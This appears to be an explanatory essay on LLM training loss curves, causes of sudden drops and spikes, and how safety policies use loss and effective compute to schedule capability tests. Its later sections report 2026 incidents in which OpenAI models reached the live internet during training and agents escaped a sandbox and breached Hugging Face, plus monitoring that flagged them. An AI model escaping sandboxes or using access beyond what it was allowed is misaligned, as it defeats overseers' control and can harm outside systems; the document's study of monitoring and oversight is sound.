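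### Predicting the whole curve

A forecast of the final loss doesn't tell a developer whether a run is on track halfway through. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that small models can provide the missing part of the curve. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict either chess moves or the contents of small images. They then rescaled each loss curve as

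ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of training completed and L₀ is the estimated floor. After rescaling, the curves for models of different sizes were nearly identical.

A scaling law can explain why. Suppose the removable loss is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the amount of training, p is the number of parameters, and the units are chosen to remove other constants. Developers who get the lowest loss for their computing power always finish training with the two terms in the same ratio, r = ν/μ. The rescaled curve is then

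ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

which doesn't depend on p. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, every model would have about 12% more removable loss halfway through training than at the end. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate changes the shape of the curve, but by about the same proportion for models of every size.

The rescaled curves matched especially closely when the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training. For much of training, the curves for models of different sizes differed by less than those from repeated runs of one model with different random starting points. A run that gets slightly ahead or behind by chance tends to stay there, so dividing its curve by its own final loss cancels much of that difference.

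Checking for this match also reveals poor training choices. In one experiment with a simpler kind of network, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it. The rescaled curves no longer matched, even for small networks whose final losses were almost the same as before.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in their Celerity language models, which have 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves matched when the models had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same averaging timescale. This timescale is the fraction of the run over which the training program in effect averages its updates. It depends on the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't match, because Meta used different values for different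 model sizes.

Rescaling a curve requires the final loss, which nobody knows during a run. Bergsma and colleagues therefore chose the final-loss value that best aligned the second quarter of the large model's run with the same part of a small model's run. They could then compare the two curves for the rest of the run.

A developer can also predict how a curve will respond to changes in the learning rate. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, use the formula

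L(t) = L₀ + A × S^(−α) − (the reduction from lowering the learning rate)

where S is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. The last term adds up the effects of all the reductions in the rate, each of which takes time to have its full effect. The researchers fitted the formula to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and used it to predict runs with other schedules, some of them three times as long. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005 nats. Predictions were less accurate for very long runs and high learning rates.

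These predictions are excellent but too coarse to reveal a rare ability. An error of 0.005 nats is more than 150 times the drop calculated earlier for an ability that matters for 1 token in 100,000. With the same gain of 3 nats on each relevant token, an ability would have to matter for about 1 token in 600 to lower the average loss by 0.005 nats. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a sharp step is easier to spot than a slow drift of the same size. But repeated runs of the smallest model that differed only in their random starting points varied by about 0.001 nats, which no formula can predict.

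### Ordinary causes of a sudden fall

The most common planned cause is a reduction in the learning rate. At a high rate, the differences between batches keep pushing the weights back and forth around a good setting. In the simplified model that Qiu and colleagues use, this adds about

¼ × (learning rate) × (variance of the gradient between batches)

to the loss, where the gradient is the slope that training follows. Lowering the rate removes part of this extra loss.

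In one run, Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut it to 0.00009. The loss gradually fell to about 0.09 nats below the loss of a run that kept the higher rate, compared at points where the two runs' learning rates had added up to the same total. This is larger than the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

A fall in loss caused by the learning rate can bring a real improvement in the model. Luo and colleagues designed a learning-rate schedule whose final loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than that of the usual one. It also raised a 400-million-parameter model's scores on five of six benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the score rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. So even when the learning rate fully explains a fall, the developer has a reason to test the model again.

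A change in the mixture of training text can lower the average loss without any learning. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows separate loss curves for the two datasets used to train IDEFICS-80B, a model that handles images and text. One dataset had a consistently lower loss, so increasing its share would have lowered the average immediately. The SuperValid experiment did change the mixture, which abruptly changed the loss but not the model's abilities.

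The loss can also fall suddenly when a model starts a second pass through its data. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) describes fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second pass and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the start of the third. Howard and Whitaker first suspected a fault in a popular training program, but other people had seen the same pattern with their own programs.

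To test whether the model was memorising questions, the researchers trained it on them twice in the same order, raising and then lowering the learning rate within each pass. Early in the second pass, the training loss fell little, because the model had first seen those questions at a low learning rate. The loss then fell sharply on questions from the high-rate part of the first pass, and rose again near the end, on questions the model had first seen after the rate had come back down. Memorisation explains this pattern well, whereas a new general ability should have helped with all the questions.

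The step is this sharp only when the whole dataset repeats at once. If repeated documents are scattered among new ones, the loss on them falls at different times and the average changes more gradually.

Accidental duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose 2% of the text in a stretch of training is passages the model has already memorised, and its loss on them is 0.5 nats instead of 2.0. The average loss falls by 0.03 nats, as much as it would for a new ability that mattered for 1 token in 100. Among the Celerity models with the most data per parameter, the larger ones' training loss fell further than expected late in the run, while their loss on held-out text stayed on its predicted path. Duplicates could produce this pattern, but Bergsma and colleagues don't identify the cause.

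When test text leaks into the training data, it lowers the validation loss as well, so the leak is harder to detect. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. Internal code is less likely to end up in the training data. In a 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said their own code was still the best text they had for measuring loss.

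Software faults can raise or lower the loss. Howard and Whitaker considered a fault in which the program lets the model keep learning while measuring its validation loss. The model then trains on the validation data, and its validation loss suddenly drops.

Faults more often do damage. In the first run of Celerity's 1.8-billion-parameter model, the smoothed training loss did not begin to rise noticeably until after 90% of training. When Bergsma and colleagues compared the run with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the loss had left its expected path at about 60%, more than 120 billion tokens earlier. The deviation had begun when the job restarted on a different set of processors. They tested different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the processors received certain amounts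 of text at a time. They fixed the code and restarted from a checkpoint before the deviation, and the run followed the expected curve.

This is the best evidence that a reference curve can reveal something the ordinary curve hides. Knowing the timing also saved the researchers from looking for repeated text near the end of training, where the rise was visible. But the model was getting worse at prediction in general, which affects the average loss much more than a rare new ability would.

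Some faults occur too rarely to show clearly in the loss curve. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, describes a rare fault in a basic addition function during the GPT-4.5 run. The fault caused wrong results without any obvious failure and took extensive work to find. OpenAI staff recalled crashes that occurred once in a hundred or a thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss.

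One sudden drop in loss in Bekman and Foreman's collection has no established cause. A 7-billion-parameter model with Llama 2's design was training from scratch on only eight passages per step. After a long period of slow progress, its loss fell from 4 to 2.5 in about 60 steps. A colleague called this a grokking moment, but the account includes no validation loss or ability tests from before and after the drop. The model might have learned something broadly useful early in training, as happens when induction heads form, but the loss curve alone isn't enough to confirm that.

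### Upward spikes and recoveries

Loss also jumps upwards. Bekman and Foreman divide these spikes into those that recover quickly, slowly or never fully. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, had one spike during training and recovered within 200 steps. A 13-billion-parameter model from the experiments before BLOOM had many spikes, some of them huge, and recovered quickly from all of them.

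Bekman and Foreman usually blame a loss spike on a stretch of bad data, such as poorly shuffled text or garbage from the web. This is partly guesswork, because the batch just before a spike often contains nothing unusual, and the problem may have started many steps earlier. Reading the batches is also slow, since one batch can contain as much text as a book. During the training of IDEFICS-80B, some spikes appeared in the losses on both datasets and others in only one. A spike in only one suggests a problem with that dataset's text, while a spike in both suggests a problem with the weights or the training program.

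Before BLOOM, the same project repeatedly failed to train a model with 104 billion parameters. In several attempts the loss rose without a spike and never came back down. For BLOOM, the developers used cleaner data, a number format that can represent a wider range of values, and an extra step that keeps the model's internal values within bounds. Training then went almost perfectly, but they made all three changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

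The recovery from a spike is a sudden fall in loss. An alarm based only on how fast the loss falls would go off at every recovery, even if the model had merely returned to its earlier performance. To avoid this, the alarm has to compare the loss with its level before the spike or with a predicted curve. A fall well below either baseline would be worth investigating.

### Telling the causes apart

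An engineer who sees an unexpected fall can start with checks that need no further training:

1. Measure the checkpoints on either side of the fall on the same held-out text. If their losses are about the same, the likely causes are a change of mixture, repeated text or a fault in how the program calculated the training loss.
2. If the loss on held-out text fell too, look at the learning-rate log. A reduction shortly before the fall may explain it, and a formula like Luo and colleagues' can estimate whether the reduction was large enough.
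3. Look up which documents the model was reading, which sources they came from and whether it had read them before. Search the training data for passages from the held-out text.
4. Check for restarts, new hardware and changes to the code at about the same time.

If the cause is still unclear, the engineer can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the drop, changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each cause would usually look like.

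| Cause | Loss on held-out text | Result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | falls | little or no fall if the rate stays high |
| New mixture of text | little immediate change | no fall with the old mixture |
| Second pass or duplicates | flat or rising | no fall on new text |
| Leaked test text | falls, but not on newly written text | no fall if the leaked text is removed |
| Software fault | depends on the fault | no fall with corrected code |
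| Recovery from a spike | returns to its earlier level | no fall if the rerun avoids the spike |
| Rapid learning | falls, perhaps only on some kinds of text | falls again with different text from the same sources |

Rerunning part of a training run is expensive but affordable. If a developer saves 60 checkpoints at regular intervals, repeating one interval costs about 1.7% of the full run, or about $17 million for a billion-dollar run. The developer also needs to have saved the data order and the state of the training program, because the weights alone aren't enough to reproduce what happened.

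Validation loss can mislead engineers about a model's ability. In one of Howard and Whitaker's experiments, validation loss rose during the third pass through the training data while the model's ranking of the answers to new questions kept improving. The model had become overconfident, and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6 | 7 |
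| Probability of the right answer on those questions | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the right answer on the others | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.95 | 1.60 |

The later model gets more answers right even though its loss is much higher. So a flat or rising validation loss suggests that a fall in training loss came from memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the model gained no ability.

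If none of the ordinary causes fits, the engineer has good reason to think the model learned something quickly. To find out what, they could compare the two checkpoints token by token, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads, and then test for the abilities the comparison suggests.

Bergsma and colleagues point out that people still have to judge, using only vague criteria, whether a run has recovered from a spike or needs restarting. In the GPT-4.5 conversation, someone asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, and was told it was probably about half the time.

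### Surprising abilities at the predicted loss

Early large language models showed the opposite case, in which an ability changes unexpectedly and the loss doesn't. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how developers can predict a model's loss on a broad range of text but not its specific abilities or outputs. For example, GPT-3's ability to do three-digit addition jumped while its overall loss declined smoothly. The paper argues that predictable overall progress encourages developers to build larger models quickly, while unpredictable abilities and outputs make the consequences of release hard to foresee.

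GPT-4 is a cleaner case because OpenAI forecast the loss for that particular run. The loss and most of the HumanEval scores matched the predictions, but the model reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. A developer who checked only whether the loss matched the forecast would have had no reason to look at that task.

The evidence from GPT-4.5 is less precise. OpenAI aimed to use about ten times as much computing power as for GPT-4. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said in a conversation reported by The Decoder that the company could project the effect of such an increase and that GPT-4.5 matched expectations. In the later conversation about the training run, staff said they could predict the loss on test text, but they described its benefits as mysterious, mentioning more common sense and a better grasp of nuance.

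These are impressions given after the fact, not checked forecasts of particular abilities. They suggest that OpenAI expected a better model without knowing exactly how it would be better. They don't show that a dangerous ability arrived unnoticed. OpenAI reported that extensive safety evaluations before release found no significant increase in risk compared with its existing models.

No developer in these records traced an unexpected fall in loss to a dangerous ability. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because the most detailed public records come from models such as BLOOM and Celerity, which probably weren't capable enough to have such abilities. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and computing power secret, and its report compares the final losses of different models without showing how GPT-4's own loss changed during training. Outsiders therefore can't check whether GPT-4's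 loss ever dropped without explanation, or what the model could do before and after such a drop.

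## How developers' safety rules use loss, and whether a drop should stop training

In April 2023, AI researchers argued online over a proposal that developers check for sudden drops in loss and suspend training when they see one. Five months later, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes Claude, published a safety policy with a more modest use for loss, which could help the company decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

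### The argument over sudden drops

Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer and head of the AI company Cohere, responded to the proposal with "my god". Many readers asked what was wrong with it, and Howard (2023) tried to explain in a thread that quotes the proposal without naming its author. This is the same Jeremy Howard who later ran the fine-tuning experiments with Whitaker. His argument has three steps:

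1. Training calculates how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts them to lower it. Inference, which means running a trained model on new data, calculates the model's outputs. Both are only calculations, so neither can have an immediate effect on the world.
2. A model can affect the world only when someone deploys it, by giving people access to it or connecting it to other systems.
3. Developers always test a model after training and before deployment.

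If all three are right, stopping a run because the loss fell prevents no harm, since none could happen before the tests. But Howard wrote that if a new model had a much lower loss than any earlier one, developers would check its practical performance extra carefully, because there might be a bug or the model might be more capable. So the dispute was mainly about whether to halt the run while they checked.

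Howard also asked readers not to defend the proposal by imagining that its author meant something more sensible. That's fair in an argument about what one person wrote, but a more careful version, in which developers pause only until they have tested the model, still needs an answer.

Even in 2023, the second step of Howard's argument left out theft. Anthropic distinguished the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. For example, someone could steal the weights, or the model could escape while employees were using it. But suspending training doesn't protect a checkpoint that already exists. If a model had already passed a danger level during training, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

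### Training that can reach outside systems

Howard's first step still describes pre-training well. The model reads stored text and predicts tokens, the training program adjusts the weights, and nothing else happens. In reinforcement learning for agents, the model writes a command, and software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends and a scorer gives a reward. Training now includes inference and action, and a command can affect anything the software can reach.

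In September 2026, a model reached the live internet while OpenAI was training it, and a monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The claim that "training has no immediate impact on the outside world" is therefore no longer true of all training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should currently train frontier models without live internet access.

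The third step has also become weaker because the testing itself can do harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests of its cyber abilities. In this July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Tests can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. Howard's case for letting a run continue depends on tests that are safe to run and good enough to rely on, though he never claimed that they catch everything.

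None of this makes a sudden drop in loss a better warning sign. During reinforcement learning the loss stays near zero regardless of what the model can do, so developers have an informative loss curve only in pre-training, when the model can't act on anything. To catch an agent that escapes its sandbox during training, they have to monitor its behaviour. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and an unfamiliar incident could be harder to spot.

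OpenAI has in fact suspended training more than once, which is the part of the 2023 proposal that Howard found most absurd:

- After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.
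- In August, OpenAI said that many other workloads involving Astra, its strongest model, would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.
- After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI cited its models' actions and early evidence that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber ability as its reasons. It did not cite a drop in loss.

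### How effective compute turns loss into a test schedule

To test models at sensible intervals, a developer needs to measure how far a model has advanced since the last test. The computing power used in training isn't a sufficient measure, because better methods and data can produce a stronger model with the same computing power. Effective compute accounts for these improvements. It is roughly the computing power that an older, fixed method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

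One way to calculate it uses loss:

1. Train a series of models with the fixed method and fit a curve that relates their loss on held-out text to computing power.
2. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
3. Find the point on the curve with that loss, and read off the computing power.

Suppose that the curve is

L = E + k × C^(−0.05)

where C is computing power, E is the floor and k is a constant. The table shows what happens to a model whose loss starts 0.5 nats above the floor. The numbers are only an illustration.

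| Effective compute | Loss above the floor (nats) | Total fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2× | 0.483 | 0.017 |
| 4× | 0.467 | 0.033 |
| 16× | 0.435 | 0.065 |

A fourfold rise in effective compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 7%, or 0.03 nats. The cut is the same whether the rise comes from more chips, cleaner data or a better training method.

Gopher and Chinchilla show the difference between actual and effective compute. They used similar amounts of computing power, but by the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss was about 19% closer to the floor. Developers who divided their computing power optimally would need about 3.8 times as much to make that improvement. Under a rule based on actual computing power, the two models would count as equal. A rule that required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute would narrowly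 fail to require one here, despite an improvement of more than 7% on MMLU.

The curve is so flat that, in the illustration, an error of just 0.01 nats in the loss changes the effective compute by a factor of 1.5. The learning rate is a bigger problem for tests in the middle of a run. Suppose that lowering it and finishing early would cut the loss from 0.52 to 0.50 nats above the floor. A developer who used the mid-run loss would underestimate the model's effective compute by a factor of 2.2, so a fourfold advance would appear to be less than twofold. Luo and colleagues produced a fall more than four times as large by cutting the learning rate. A developer can reduce the error by lowering the learning rate on a copy of the model before measuring its loss, or by comparing the run with earlier ones at the same point in their schedules.

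### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by tracking how a model's capabilities grew, and gave "cross-entropy loss on a test set" as an example. Loss was only one possible measure, and it was loss on test text rather than training loss. The rule did not distinguish between sudden and gradual drops in loss.

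The policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests so that a model would fail them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would pass one round of tests just below the warning level, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next round. It would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous. If the second round fell on day 50 of a run that used computing power at a steady rate, testers would have until about day 75.

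Anthropic promised that if the tests gave a warning before it had put the required security in place, it would pause training and work out how serious the risk was. Training would therefore stop because of a test result, and the loss would at most determine when the test took place.

In its 2024 review of the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days later than this schedule required. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and considered the danger small for the time being, since abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

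The 2024 revision lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks and no longer mentioned loss. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science. That plan would allow Anthropic to use loss on selected text, but it called the choice of method an open research question. Anthropic also promised that if it couldn't secure a model that needed stronger protection, it would monitor later models during pre-training and pause training of any that became as capable as that one.

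Under a fourfold rule, a model could improve substantially at one kind of task without triggering a full assessment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of practical programming, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Yet the company said the improvement fell short of a fourfold increase in effective compute. The rule measured general progress, and programming ability had advanced faster.

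The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines depend on the calendar, on how a model is used and on Anthropic's own judgement of it, not on loss or a multiple of effective compute.

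This arrangement is looser than the one from 2023. Under the fourfold rule, Anthropic could have to test a model in the middle of a run because it had reached a set number, although outsiders could not check that number. The "significantly more capable" standard can cover abilities that loss would miss, but someone has to notice them first, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to look for them at a fixed point during training.

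### What triggers a test elsewhere

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the twelve AI developers that had published such policies. It found that developers typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Two early policies also used effective compute to decide when to test. In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither company made a fall in loss a trigger for testing.

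Testing at every twofold increase requires twice as many tests as testing at every fourfold increase over the same range, because two doublings make a fourfold increase. On the curve above, the loss would fall by about 0.017 nats between tests under OpenAI's rule and by about 0.043 under Google DeepMind's. A change in the learning rate could hide even the larger drop.

OpenAI has since decided to replace its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began the rewrite after Astra came close to the framework's critical level for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would not depend on the run's loss. The company hopes the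 documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers make before an aircraft flies or a nuclear plant operates.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The threshold counts only the calculations actually performed, so a better training method doesn't count towards it. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to choose their own trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments, and suggests measures such as time, training compute and stage of development. Loss isn't among the suggestions, though a developer could presumably add it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

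OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the EU rules and a similar Californian law, applies to models the company has released. It applies to models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A model could therefore gain a dangerous ability during pre-training, before the framework required anyone to assess it.

| Rule | What triggers a test, review or report | Role of loss |
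|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | fourfold rise in effective compute, including mid-run; every three months | one possible measure of effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | fourfold rise in effective compute; six months of other improvements; decision of a responsible officer | not named |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | every three to six months; release or internal use of a significantly more capable or risky model | no role in the timing |
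| OpenAI, 2023 | more than a doubling of effective compute | not a trigger |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | sixfold rise in effective compute; every three months of fine-tuning progress | not a trigger |
| EU Code of Practice | points that the developer chooses | not among the suggestions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run | not a trigger |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | moving a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release | not a trigger |

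### Comparing the triggers

Consider a pre-training run that lasts 100 days, costs a billion dollars and saves 60 checkpoints at regular intervals.

| Trigger | Cost of tracking it | Longest wait for a test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual computing power | almost nothing | 75 days under a fourfold rule | better methods and data |
| Calendar time | nothing | 90 days under a three-month rule | how fast the model is changing |
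| Loss on held-out text | very little | hours after a large fall, but possibly forever for a rare ability | rare abilities, better prompts and tools |
| Automated tests on every checkpoint | moderate | less than 2 days | abilities that have no test or that the tests fail to bring out |

The 75 days result from measuring progress in multiples of computing power. If a developer tests a model a quarter of the way through its run, the model won't have used four times as much computing power until the run ends, so three quarters of the training takes place before the next test. If the developer instead counts from the last model it tested, a new model that finishes at 3.9 times that model's effective compute never triggers a test.

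Safety rules based on elapsed time account for improvements in prompts and tools, which can't be measured by loss or compute, though time seems a crude measure. In 2025 Anthropic still measured these improvements in months because it had no better way to add up their effects.

Direct tests at checkpoints provide the most relevant evidence with the shortest wait. An automated multiple-choice test can run on every checkpoint, but seriously testing whether a model can help with a weapon takes specialists and usually some fine-tuning. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic hoped to finish a full assessment within about a month. If such an assessment began on day 50 of a training run, then by the time the results arrived, the run would have used 1.6 times as much computing power as it had by day 50.

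The sensible compromise is to use quick tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it proposed starting with a simple test and continuing to harder ones only if the model did well. Loss on held-out text can be used in the same way, so a large unexpected fall is a reason to run a thorough test early. But a model can gain a dangerous ability without its average loss changing, so a loss that stays on its predicted path isn't a reason to postpone or skip a scheduled test.

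### What to do when the loss drops

Cost is a weaker objection to suspending training than it first appears. In the example run, a day's pause wastes about $10 million of computing time, so three day-long false alarms would waste $30 million, or 3% of the run's cost. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, so at least one large developer accepts a much larger expense for safety.

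A better objection is that a pause usually gains little. Testers can work on a saved checkpoint while the run continues, and an extra day of training on day 50 adds only 2% to the computation used so far. If abilities grow gradually, the model will hardly have changed by the time the first results come back. A pause also doesn't remove an ability the model has already gained.

However, a sudden drop that nobody can explain is evidence that the model has learned something quickly rather than gradually. That gives the developer less reason to trust the assumption behind Anthropic's original safety margin, which was that a model just below the warning level would need several times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the illustration, an unexplained fall of 0.03 nats on held-out text would correspond to a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 rule would then have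 required new tests, even though it doesn't mention sudden drops.

A reasonable policy would be to check first for ordinary causes of the drop, such as a lower learning rate or repeated text. If none explains it, the developer would test the checkpoints on either side. A short pause makes sense if the drop is large, the model was already close to a warning level, and the developer doesn't yet have the security a more dangerous model would need. Otherwise the run can continue until a test finds something concerning. When an agent in training does something it shouldn't, the developer should stop it at once, without waiting for a capability test. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

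Outsiders may soon be able to examine some of these decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will receive selected training checkpoints, and that OpenAI has also released data on its models' perplexity over time. If assessors had a large run's full loss record and its checkpoints, they could look for unexplained drops and test what the model could do before and after each one.
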